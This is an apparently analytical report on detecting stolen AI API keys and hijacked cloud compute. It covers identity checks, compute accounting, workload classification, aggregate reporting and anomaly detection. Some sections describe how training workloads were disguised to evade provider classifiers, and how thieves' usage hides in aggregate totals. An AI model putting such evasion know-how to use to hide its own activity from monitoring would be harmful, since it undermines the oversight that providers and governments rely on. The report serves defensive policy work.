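The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) is a group of industry executives who advise the US president. In a 2023 working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, the committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure by foreign attackers.

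The committee relied largely on briefings from experts in government and industry. Some argued that the most dangerous attackers, such as hackers working for governments, were also the most likely to get past identity checks, because they could pose as Americans or work from systems they had already broken into. Committee members repeatedly asked whether providers could tell foreign users from domestic ones, and got no easy or consistent answer.

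Briefers also warned of side effects. Criminals would pay more for convincing false identities, and the extra personal data providers collected could leak in a breach. Some attackers would move to providers abroad that do not cooperate with American investigators. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their government would learn what they had told the provider.

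Some government officials thought that identity checks would make it easier to monitor threats, partly because providers would all collect the same kinds of data. But one official admitted to having no data on whether requiring the checks would be useful. Briefers disagreed about whether banking was a good model, and some people from the financial sector thought that even their own sector's checks had limited value. One difference is that customers can open a cloud account much faster than a bank account.

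NSTAC's conclusion rests on expert opinion, and the committee admitted it had seen no rigorous studies of the alternatives. Its members' companies would also have had to pay for some of the checks. The plan it was judging involved collecting national identity numbers, a requirement the Commerce Department left out of its proposal a few months later as too burdensome. But the proposal kept the distinction between foreign and domestic customers, so the point about attackers who pose as Americans still applies. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF likewise supported the later proposal's aim but expected its methods to be ineffective.

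### Costs for offenders and warnings for owners

Supporters of identity checks can argue that the checks are worthwhile even if they don't stop the most skilled attackers, because they may deter people who would use a false name only if it were easy. According to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*, the reasoning behind the US plan is that having to hand over personal data could deter criminals, who don't want to be linked to their activities.

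Stricter identity checks also raise costs for anyone who needs many accounts. If a check added an assumed $50 to the cost of opening each false account, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost an extra $1 million, and its operator would have to pay the $50 again for every replacement. This is a good argument for using checks against operations like the one Anthropic described. The added cost would do little to deter a thief with a stolen key, who doesn't have to open an account.

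Verified records also help after a theft because the provider knows whom to call. The invented company loses about $208 for every hour the thief continues, and the three-person team in Mexico lost about $1,700 an hour on average. A working phone number could therefore save a victim a lot of money, particularly at night or on a weekend.

Identity records can help a provider contact a customer whose credentials were stolen, but they don't help the provider detect the misuse in the first place. They also list the company's owners and directors, while the person who can cancel a key may be a programmer who isn't listed. Providers could get much of the same benefit by asking each customer for a security contact and checking once a year that the contact still works, which would cost far less than investigating the customer's shareholders.

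Calling the account owner can also help distinguish the cases in the table. A genuine company can check its own systems and say whether it recognises the requests. Someone who opened an account under a false identity may not answer. But an owner who misused the account could claim that someone stole the key, so the provider would need other evidence before accepting this.

### Whether stricter checks lead to more theft

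If false accounts become harder to open, some offenders may steal real ones. NSTAC similarly argued that stricter rules for foreign customers give foreign attackers more reason to look American. An American company's account would suit this purpose well, since the 2024 proposal would not require the provider to verify it.

Stolen company accounts can also be used much more heavily than false ones. The false accounts that Anthropic found averaged about 670 exchanges each, while Google's report describes more than 500,000 calls made at one victim's expense. The comparison is rough, because an exchange may not equal a call and the average hides large differences between accounts. But it suggests that one good company key could replace hundreds of false accounts.

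However, many thieves want somebody else to pay and aren't trying to avoid an identity check. A student who buys cheap access from a reseller could usually open an account under their own name, and stricter or looser registration would have little effect on the price. Stricter checks are more likely to affect people whom the provider would refuse, or who can't risk having their names on record.

There is no direct evidence that identity checks have increased the theft of AI credentials. The demand that Unit 42 linked to regional sales restrictions shows that people look for another way in when they can't become customers. But the obstacle was their location rather than an identity check, and resellers can use false accounts as well as stolen ones. In guidance published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, several agencies predict that pressure on hosting companies that tolerate crime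 could similarly force criminals to move to legitimate providers. That forecast is about where criminals rent servers, so it is of little use in judging whether they would steal accounts.

The timing of events in 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic announced tighter verification in February, and Google saw an organised trade in stolen access by the autumn. But Sysdig had already described thieves preparing to resell stolen access in a May 2024 report, and companies' growing use of AI has given thieves more keys to steal. A better test would compare reports of stolen keys before and after a provider tightened its checks, and make the same comparison over the same months for providers that hadn't changed theirs.

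Checks could still reduce the total amount of abuse even if some offenders switch to theft. Suppose 700 offenders use false accounts and 300 use stolen ones. Stricter checks stop 560 of the 700. A quarter of those stopped, 140 people, turn to theft, and the rest give up. The total number of offenders falls by 42 percent, from 1,000 to 580, but the number using innocent customers' accounts rises by 47 percent, from 300 to 440.

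## Measuring how much compute an account uses, and for what

When a thief takes over an account, the verified name on it stays the same, but the amount and type of computing may change. Providers can measure both on the machines they rent out. Heim and colleagues based much of their proposal on these measurements, mainly to help governments check on the few companies that train the most powerful AI models. Providers can use the same measurements to detect some thefts of rented machines, but they reveal very little about stolen keys for hosted models.

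### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect their data centres, hardware and networks to prevent theft of the models and data inside. As record keepers, they store information about their customers and how much computing each one uses. As verifiers, they check what customers tell them, for example whether a customer that claims to be training several small models is really training one large one. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

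Providers already keep records and close accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They also think providers can measure how much compute a customer uses, and can probably recognise very large training and inference jobs. Providers cannot currently check from outside which model or training data a customer uses.

A careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but probably not a well-funded group of hackers working for a government. Locks, guards and firewalls also do little to stop a thief who logs in with a valid credential.

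Heim and colleagues assess how easily a customer could falsify each kind of data. The last column of the table adds how a credential theft would affect the data.

| Data | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? | Would a theft change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Who holds the account | Much of it | Only the IP addresses and access times |
| Type of machine and hours of use | Amount of computing, and roughly what kind | Hardly or not at all | Yes, if the thief starts new machines |
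| Power use and traffic between machines | Amount and kind of computing | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency | Yes, if the thief adds work or does a different kind |
| Activity of the chips in each machine | Amount and kind of computing | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency | Yes, even on machines the owner already rents |

Machine hours are useful because the provider's own billing system counts them, so a thief can't rent a chip without adding to the total, even by giving a false reason for wanting it.

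However, most of the published thefts fall outside the proposal, because it leaves out ready-made models.

### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how many operations a customer or a workload has consumed. (A workload is a computing task, such as training a model.) The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

**operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use**

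The peak is the highest speed the chip can reach. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves on average, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

As an example, Heim and colleagues take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a US order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. They estimate that it would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. They don't state the chip speed behind this estimate. At an assumed peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the sum is:

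60,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is more than 50% above the 10^26 in the example. The total would be 10^26 if the peak speed were about 630 trillion operations per second, or if the customer used only about 38,000 chips. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument that few customers could reach the threshold, but it shows that two people who make different assumptions about the same chips could disagree about whether a customer has crossed a threshold.

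Providers can estimate an account's compute use from just billing data and an assumed utilisation, or with less guesswork from hardware readings. Heim and colleagues call these theoretical and empirical estimates. Chips contain counters that track how many instructions they carry out. Providers can also measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory, how much passes between machines, and how much power the hardware draws. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

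The difference matters if an intruder runs software on machines the owner already rents. Suppose a company reserves eight H100s around the clock and uses 30 percent of their capacity. An intruder then raises utilisation to 75 percent. The company still pays for 192 chip-hours a day, so an estimate from billing data stays the same. Readings from the chips would show daily operations rising from about 2 × 10^20 to about 5 × 10^20.

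Some researchers want chips to keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, classes this one as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism and another four years before enough chips would have it. Such a counter would improve estimates of how much work the chips did, but it wouldn't show who ordered the work.

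Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the running total, because a customer could split a large training run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. The rate is also better for detecting theft. When a thief starts 80 chips, the number of chips running may double, while a total built up over two years barely changes.

### What stolen money buys in chips

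A theft can ruin the victim financially and still use far less compute than the proposal's threshold. If a thief runs up $1 million in charges for H100s, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, they get 400,000 chip-hours. With the same chip speed and utilisation as before, that is about 5 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 1/200 of the threshold.

| Charges to the victim | Chip-hours at $2.50 | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
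|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,000 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1/41,000 |
| $100,000 | 40,000 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1/2,100 |
| $1 million | 400,000 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/200 |
| $207 million | 83 million | 10^26 | All of it |

The thief in the invented example, spending $5,000 a day, would take 113 years to reach the threshold.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rental price. If an H100 costs $1.25 an hour, $1 million would buy about 1/100 of the threshold, and at $5 about 1/400. $1 million would buy the full amount only if an H100 cost little more than a cent an hour. Even a thief who could keep the chips working at their full peak speed would get only about 1/70 of the threshold.

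A lower threshold would catch more thefts, but it would also flag many more honest customers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and $1 million of stolen rental would come to only about 1/20 of that. A threshold low enough to catch this theft would also flag every customer who spent $1 million on the same chips, so an absolute limit can't separate the thief from those customers.

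Comparing a customer's use with its own past use works much better than checking it against a national threshold. A company that normally spends $200 a day on chips and suddenly spends $100,000 has increased its use 500-fold, but is still far below such a threshold. The provider already has the billing data needed to notice the increase.

### Recognising the type of work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of task a machine is running from technical measurements, using physical differences between tasks. When a model answers a question, the chips carry out one forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much computing as reading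 it.

According to Heim and colleagues, large training runs are also recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet.

Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95 percent across ten model architectures, or basic designs of AI model. The data came from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released 3,430 jobs from this cluster, each labelled with the model behind it, and invited other researchers to train programs that could work out the label from one minute of readings. Seven sensors on each chip recorded how busy the chip and its memory were, their temperatures, how much memory was free and in use, and the power draw.

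Tang and colleagues' best program reached 93 percent using a minute from the middle of each job. The same method reached only 82 percent using the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin similarly, by loading data. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) later reported more than 95 percent on data from the same cluster.

These results are less relevant to monitoring than they appear. Every labelled job was a training run, so the programs were only distinguishing which model was being trained. Ansari describes the 95 percent as accuracy in "identifying AI training", but measuring that requires examples of inference or non-AI work, and the labelled data had none. The mix of jobs was also unusual by current standards, with about 86 percent involving models for images and only about 11 percent involving language models.

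Heim and colleagues give three reasons why such results may not carry over to a commercial cloud:

- Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use.
- They tested only a few kinds and sizes of hardware.
- An error rate of even 5 percent may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Newer work has largely addressed the second reason, at least for Nvidia chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to distinguish training from all other workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. A classifier that learned from only one consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips, but one that learned from eight types scored above 99 percent on the ninth.

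The other two reasons still apply. Rahman and Tajdari also ran all 1,404 jobs themselves. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time over the whole collection, with a false positive rate of 3.06 percent. At that rate, a provider that classified 1,000 customers once each, none of whom had ever trained a model, would wrongly flag about 31. A provider can set the classifier to flag fewer honest customers, but it will then miss more training.

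### When someone disguises the work

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether workload classification holds up against deliberate disguise. Two tests have appeared since, the first by Rahman and Tajdari. They alternated between inventing disguises for training workloads and improving the classifier, over five rounds and 20 families of disguise.

A classifier trained only on honest jobs did badly and missed some disguises every time. After training on examples of the disguises, it recognised all of them. In the more realistic test, on disguises it had never seen, its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. Detection of those ranged from 43 to 87 percent. When training was spread over several chips, detection was at least 99.6 percent, which is encouraging because large models need many chips.

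All of this assumes the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable on an ordinary rented machine, where the customer controls their own programs but not the provider's underlying system, but less safe on a "bare metal" machine, where the customer runs all the software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by measuring electrical current from outside the hardware. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded for five seconds at a time, taking ten million readings a second. From 930 recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

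Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four kinds of disguised training. They trained the program on three kinds at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the kinds at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at one telltale part of training raised detection of the hardest kind to at least 98 percent. The researchers designed the rule for that kind, so it may work less well against new disguises. They also tested only one chip. To use the method, a provider or regulator would have to attach probes to its machines.

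Both tests suggest that a provider could detect most hidden training on its machines, but neither involved stolen accounts. This matters because one of the main arguments in the field is that disguising training is too expensive to be worthwhile. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's test slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A company that pays for its own chips has a strong reason to avoid such a loss. A thief also loses time and capacity, but the account's owner pays for the wasted hours.

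Most thieves probably don't need these disguises, though. The disguises would help someone who needs to hide the training of a large model, but thieves who resell access or run a small model in a victim's cloud are doing something that thousands of honest customers also do.

### A hijacked account that starts machines

Google's September report describes a case where an intruder started large machines in a customer's name. Compute accounting could help in a case like this if the provider compares the account's current usage with its past usage.

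Suppose a thief takes over the invented company's whole account and starts ten machines with eight H100s each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the machines cost $4,800 a day. The company has only used a hosted model before, so its chip-hours rise from zero to 1,920 a day. The provider can detect that change from chip-hours alone, without a classifier or an estimate of operations.

An account with large and irregular use is harder to judge. If a company rents anywhere between 100 and 500 chips depending on its projects, a thief's extra 80 may go unnoticed. The type of work could then provide a second signal if, for example, the company normally trains models and the thief runs a finished model for paying customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with 30, so a provider could detect the change within minutes, whereas charges appear on the billing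 page five hours late.

But honest customers change their work too. A company that has just finished training a model will usually want to run it, and that switch from training to inference would look the same. The provider would have to ask the owner whether they made the change. If the thief is doing the same kind of work as the owner, the classifier won't detect a change, and the only evidence will be extra chip-hours or busier chips.

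Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they intend to do with a large cluster, then running a classifier to check that the work matches. A mismatch could be a sign of theft as well as dishonesty, but the declaration would have to come from the account's real owner. If the provider asks for one only when somebody orders new machines, a thief can fill it in truthfully and the classifier will find no mismatch. A declaration is more useful if it was made before the theft or if the provider confirms it with a known contact at the customer's company.

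A provider that detects theft by looking for changes in an account's use could tolerate consistent classification errors, though it would still have trouble with labels that switch back and forth at random. If a classifier always mistakes a film studio's graphics work for training, the label will be wrong but will stay the same until the work changes. The same error would matter more to a government enforcing rules on training, because it would lead the government to accuse an innocent customer.

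The main obstacle to catching thefts this way is the number of accounts. Heim and colleagues proposed close checks on a small group of very large customers, partly to protect everybody else's privacy. Stolen accounts can be of any size, so a provider would have to watch far more customers. Heim and colleagues also warn that some readings from the chips could expose details of a customer's data. The provider could limit the intrusion by starting with billing records and looking at chip readings only when an account's chip-hours change sharply. This would miss an intruder who uses machines the account's owner already rents, because the chip-hours wouldn't change.

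### A stolen key for a hosted model

The chips that run a hosted model usually handle requests from many customers at once, so a reading of power use or chip activity can't be attributed to a single key.

The provider could instead estimate a key's operations from its tokens. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the invented example, the thief sends 50,000 requests a day, or about 950 million tokens if each request is as long as the sample in AWS's documentation. Assuming the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, those requests take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a day, and the company's own 20,000 requests take about 0.8 × 10^20.

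The thief's use is 2.5 times the company's, the same ratio as in requests or dollars. Converting tokens to operations multiplies both figures by the same number, so it adds no evidence of theft. It does make the total comparable with the regulatory threshold, which the thief would need about 1,400 years to reach. The threshold wouldn't cover the thief's use anyway, because it applies to training a model and the thief is only using one.

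Workload classification is no more helpful. The company and the thief both send text to a trained model, so a perfect classifier would label all 70,000 requests as inference. Even if a thief used the key to copy the model's abilities, the requests would still be inference, because the training would take place later on other machines.

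## What is lost and gained when usage is reported in totals

A provider can measure an account's usage without reporting it to anyone outside the company, and Heim and colleagues treat record-keeping and reporting as separate duties. In many cases, they would let the provider keep its records private unless existing law requires disclosure, for instance in response to a warrant. For very large training runs, they think a government might reasonably want a report without having to ask. Whether anyone outside the provider could learn of a stolen key depends on what the provider reports and in how much detail.

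### Four kinds of report

A threshold notice tells a government that one customer has passed a set amount of computing.

A periodic total gives the combined usage of many customers over several months. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed that American providers report every six months the total AI computing they had contracted to each region of the world.

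A case report describes one suspicious account or event. Laws already require compute providers to send such reports when they find child sexual abuse material.

A shared warning goes to other providers and contains technical details, such as an IP address that a thief has used.

| Report | Who receives it | How soon | Would a stolen key appear in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice | Government | When a customer nears or passes the threshold | Almost never, and then under the victim's name |
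| Periodic total | Government, perhaps also the public | After months | Its usage is in the sum, but nobody can pick it out |
| Case report | Government or police | Hours to weeks after someone notices the theft | Yes, if someone has noticed |
| Shared warning | Other providers | Minutes to days after someone notices | The thief's addresses would, and the key itself need not |

The times for case reports and shared warnings are rough estimates.

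### Executive Order 14110 and the duties that remain

The best-known threshold notices come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), a model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. These conditions applied until the Commerce Secretary set others.

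Providers were supposed to report any foreign customer that trained such a model, while American developers reported their own training runs. Companies that owned or were building a cluster above 10^20 operations per second also had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At the chip speed assumed earlier, it would need about 101,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training a leading model, and the 60,000 chips in their own example would fall short of it. The thief's 80 chips in the earlier example have less than a thousandth of the required speed. A cluster report also describes the provider's machines, not their users, so a theft wouldn't change it.

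President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), though Ansari names Order 14179. Ansari argues that the 2023 order still showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable. This is doubtful for the reports on foreign customers, because the rule that would have implemented them appears never to have taken effect.

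*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is a newer order, dated 2 June 2026. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and it explicitly rules out licensing. The early access is voluntary and concerns new models, so it would reveal nothing about stolen keys.

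In the European Union, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A stolen key would presumably matter under this duty only if the thief did something serious with the model. The EU also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report periodic totals, such as energy use, data traffic and the amount of data processed. A thief's requests would add slightly to all of these totals.

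Britain relies on voluntary agreements that let its AI Security Institute test models before release. Ansari points out that the EU, Britain and the 2023 US order all depend on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China among the countries trying to introduce reporting duties. China's current requirements for cloud providers are unconfirmed, and so is whether any US state law or newer federal rule makes providers report customers' usage.

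### How a total hides a theft

The invented company's daily spending averages $2,000, with a standard deviation of $400. The thief adds $5,000, or 12.5 standard deviations, which is obvious to anyone looking at that key alone.

Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers like this one and reports only their combined spending, which averages $20 million a day. The theft raises the total by 0.025 percent. Whether anyone could notice depends on how much the total normally varies.

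If the customers' spending is independent, one company's busy day often coincides with another's quiet day, and the differences partly cancel out. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, makes this easy to calculate, because the variances of independent amounts add up. Each key has a variance of 400², or 160,000. For 10,000 keys the variance is 1.6 billion, and the square root of that is $40,000. For any number of keys *n*:

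**standard deviation of the total = √(n × 400²) = 400 × √n**

The theft is still $5,000 however many keys are in the total, so in standard deviations it shrinks with the square root of *n*.

| Keys in the total | Average daily total | Standard deviation | Size of the theft in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $400 | 12.5 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $4,000 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $40,000 | 0.125 |
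| 1 million | $2 billion | $400,000 | 0.0125 |

If a regulator investigates any daily total more than three standard deviations above average, it could notice this theft in a total covering up to 17 keys. In a total covering 10,000 keys, about 24 such thefts would have to happen on the same day to be noticed. A single theft of $1 million in a day would raise that larger total by 25 standard deviations, so daily totals could in principle expose the very largest thefts.

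In practice even that is unlikely, because customers' demand tends to rise and fall together. Most companies do more on weekdays, and many will try a popular new model in the same week. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated amounts and 1 for amounts that move in perfect step. If every pair of keys has a correlation *r*, the formula becomes:

**standard deviation of the total = 400 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))**

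With an assumed correlation of only 0.1 between keys, the standard deviation for 10,000 keys rises from $40,000 to about $1.27 million. The $5,000 theft is then 0.004 standard deviations and the $1 million theft about 0.8. It would take about 760 of the smaller thefts on one day to reach three standard deviations. A provider can correct for predictable changes such as weekends, but not for the launch of a model that nobody has used before.

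### Late figures under the victim's name

Adding up days has the same effect as adding up keys. Over a 90-day quarter, the company spends $180,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $3,800 if spending on each day is independent of the others. A one-day theft of $5,000 would add 1.3 standard deviations to that total. The theft could therefore go unnoticed in a quarterly report, even one that listed every key separately. If the thief stopped after eight hours, the cost would be about $1,670, or 0.44 standard deviations.

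The figures would also arrive too late to help the victim. If the thief started on the first day of the quarter and nobody noticed, the company would owe an extra $450,000 by the time the provider compiled its report.

Providers also attribute stolen usage to the victim, which could mislead a government that relies on regional totals. Heim and Egan wanted the Commerce Department to notice, for example, a sharp rise in computing by companies based in China. Such a rise could mean that developers were splitting their work to avoid a reporting threshold, or moving small jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. If they used stolen American keys instead, the usage would be counted in the American total, and the Chinese total would not change. A few thefts would hardly affect either total, but a flat Chinese total wouldn't prove that nobody in China was using American computing.

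### What banks report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, whether or not they suspect anything. These reports resemble threshold notices. Banks must also report activity that looks suspicious, and these reports are more like case reports, since somebody has to judge whether a transaction makes sense for that customer.

Egan and Heim describe how some customers responded to the $10,000 limit by dividing large sums into smaller ones and spreading them over several days or accounts, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in itself, so a customer can break the law by splitting up legally earned money.

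A spending limit of $10,000 a day would catch some stolen keys, including the one that cost the three-person team in Mexico about $41,000 a day. It would miss the theft from the hypothetical company, because the company and the thief together spend only $7,000 a day. Lowering the limit would flag more honest customers, just as lowering a compute threshold would.

Splitting is also harder to detect when the accounts are stolen. A bank can add up all the cash that one person deposits. But if a reseller uses 50 stolen keys, its usage is divided among 50 customers even if it makes no effort to hide, so adding up each customer's usage would not show the reseller's total.

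Suspicious-activity reports are a better model, because a provider can compare an account's activity with its past activity. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI rules, in which a provider would report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending all its measurements.

When a bank reports suspicious activity, it treats the account holder as a possible suspect, and US law forbids it to tell them about the report. When a key is stolen, though, the account holder is the victim. A rule copied from banking could make providers slower to warn the only party that can say whether the usage is permitted. Providers should tell the account holder first and the government afterwards, unless there is evidence that the account holder is responsible.

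Penalties would also need to be designed carefully. The fine on the Bank of Boston led other banks to report, as intended. But if a cloud provider could be fined for missing a theft and not for a false alarm, it would have reason to report every customer whose usage was unusually high for a day. The government would then receive many reports on honest companies, and investigators would have less time for each real theft.

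### What totals are good for

A total hides a theft for the same reason that it protects honest customers. If the invented company spends an extra $5,000 on a secret project, that spending is as hard to find among 10,000 keys as the thief's. A competitor or an official who sees only the total learns nothing useful about either. The protection is weaker in smaller groups. In a total of five similar keys, the extra $5,000 would be 5.6 standard deviations, so a regulator that asks for figures by small region or industry could expose individual customers.

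Individual records are much more sensitive than totals, because a key log can identify the employee behind each request. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protect people, so they are a bigger obstacle to searching employees' logs for stolen keys than to Heim and colleagues' plan for a few large companies.

Foreign customers may also object to having their records sent to Washington. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Reporting a total for each region every six months would raise few of these objections. Heim and Egan expect this to cost providers little because providers probably track the figures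 already.

Governments also need totals for many policy questions. Heim and colleagues mention unequal access to computing, the market power of a few companies and the environmental effects of data centres. An official deciding whether universities need a national computing centre, for example, does not need a list of individual requests.

A government could also learn something about theft from totals if it asked for counts of stolen credentials instead of total spending. Each provider would report its number of confirmed thefts and active keys, without having to name victims. Two hundred thefts would be a rate of 1 in 5,000 among a million keys, but 1 in 50 among 10,000 keys. The figures would include thefts that security companies never hear about, and every provider would report them in the same form.

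Such a count would still leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Suppose thieves steal 1,000 keys every year, and providers go from detecting 20 percent of the thefts to detecting 40 percent. The reported number would double from 200 to 400 even though theft hadn't increased, and the provider with the best detection might look like the least secure. Providers could make the count more informative by also reporting how they discovered each theft and how long the thief had been using the key. A fall in the typical time before discovery would be a sign of better detection.

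A provider can also test each key before adding up the results. For example, it could report how many keys had more than tripled their spending that day, and the invented company's key would be included in the count. A key whose spending jumped that much because of a product launch would be counted too, so the total couldn't prove that any particular key was stolen. But an unusually high count would give the government a reason to ask what had happened, and it could ask without knowing any customer's name.

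### Pooling records across providers

Each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari lists this as a main weakness of provider records, because nobody combines them across companies. Someone who uses many victims' accounts at several providers may attract little attention at any of them.

Suppose an intruder sends requests through one server using keys stolen from 12 unrelated accounts, four at each of three providers. Suppose also that each provider investigates any address used with ten or more unrelated accounts. Each would see only four accounts and would not investigate, but if the providers pooled their records, they would see all 12. If one owner then confirmed a theft, the providers could warn the other 11.

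A shared address wouldn't prove theft, because some legitimate services, such as coding tools, call AI models from their own servers using keys their customers have given them. The providers would have to ask the keys' owners whether they recognised the service.

Heim and colleagues want providers to exchange information for a different reason, to catch developers who split a training run among several of them. They think this would be difficult if the threshold were slightly above the size of current models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and divide the work among them unnoticed.

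Training is hard to split across providers because the chips must constantly exchange data, but that reassurance doesn't extend to stolen keys for hosted models, where each request can be handled separately. A reseller can easily send one customer's prompt to one provider and the next customer's to another.

Egan and Heim suggest limiting what providers reveal to each other by using private set intersection, a technique for finding entries that two lists share. In one version, each provider scrambles the entries on its list with a secret number and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own number. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an entry on both lists comes out identical. The providers can then find the matches without reading the rest of each other's lists.

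Heim and Egan would use this to find customers with heavy usage at more than one provider. Comparing customers wouldn't expose the intruder in the example, because the 12 keys belong to 12 different companies. Providers would have to compare details that stay the same whichever account the intruder uses, such as IP addresses or the name of the program sending the requests. They would also need to compare times, since an address may belong to somebody else a day later.

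Cloud companies are competitors, so US antitrust law may restrict what they tell each other. A list of customers and their spending would be particularly sensitive, because a rival could use it to set prices or win customers. Technical warnings are safer to share. Egan and Heim cite a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they still want the government to publish guidance specifically for compute providers.

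Heim and Egan also propose sending information only from providers to the government, which would ease the antitrust problem. For stolen keys, the government would have to send warnings back, or no provider would learn that an address had appeared at another provider. The government could return only the matches, but it would hold the combined list. Customers outside the United States might dislike that even more than an exchange between companies.

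Privacy law is another obstacle. An IP address can count as personal data in the EU, so providers need a legal basis for sharing it, and preventing fraud is a plausible one. The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues read allow providers to exchange information with other companies to prevent and detect fraud, but it is unclear whether any providers warn each other about stolen AI access this way.

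The commercial incentives may be harder to change. A provider that reports many thefts could look careless next to one that reports none, and much of the benefit of its warnings would go to competitors' customers. A provider also loses less from a theft if the victim has to pay the bill, as the team in Mexico was told to do. A law requiring providers to share warnings would reduce the disadvantage of being the only one to share them.

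Some warnings can reach other providers without the providers sharing data with each other. The intruders Sysdig described were checking credentials for several AI services, so a company that has lost one key may have lost others from the same computer. Its provider can advise the company to replace its keys for every service, and the company can contact the other providers itself.

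## Spotting a stolen key from its own usage log

Total usage combines the activity of every key, but a key log can show what each key is doing. The owner or the provider can use it to compare a key's use today with its normal use, which security engineers call anomaly detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts this with signature detection, which looks for patterns that engineers have defined in advance as attacks. Anomaly detection suits stolen keys because each of the thief's requests is valid on its own, and often only the change in the key's overall use looks suspicious.

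### From log to alert

The detector first builds a baseline, a description of the key's normal activity over a past period such as 30 days. For the invented company, the baseline would include average spending of $2,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $400. Suppose it also shows that the requests come from one server, mostly during working hours, and go to a single model.

The detector then compares new activity with the baseline. Each kind of change can have an innocent explanation.

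| What the detector compares | Change that could mean theft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Spending more than triples | A product launch |
| Source | Requests come from an unfamiliar address | The company has moved its program to another server |
| Timing | Heavy use begins at night | A new overnight job |
| Model | Calls go to a model the company has never used | A trial of a new release |
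| Permissions | The account gains new services or asks for a higher quota | A new project |

The last row comes from the log of administrative changes, not from the model calls. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, mentions that an intruder may request higher quotas before using more of a model.

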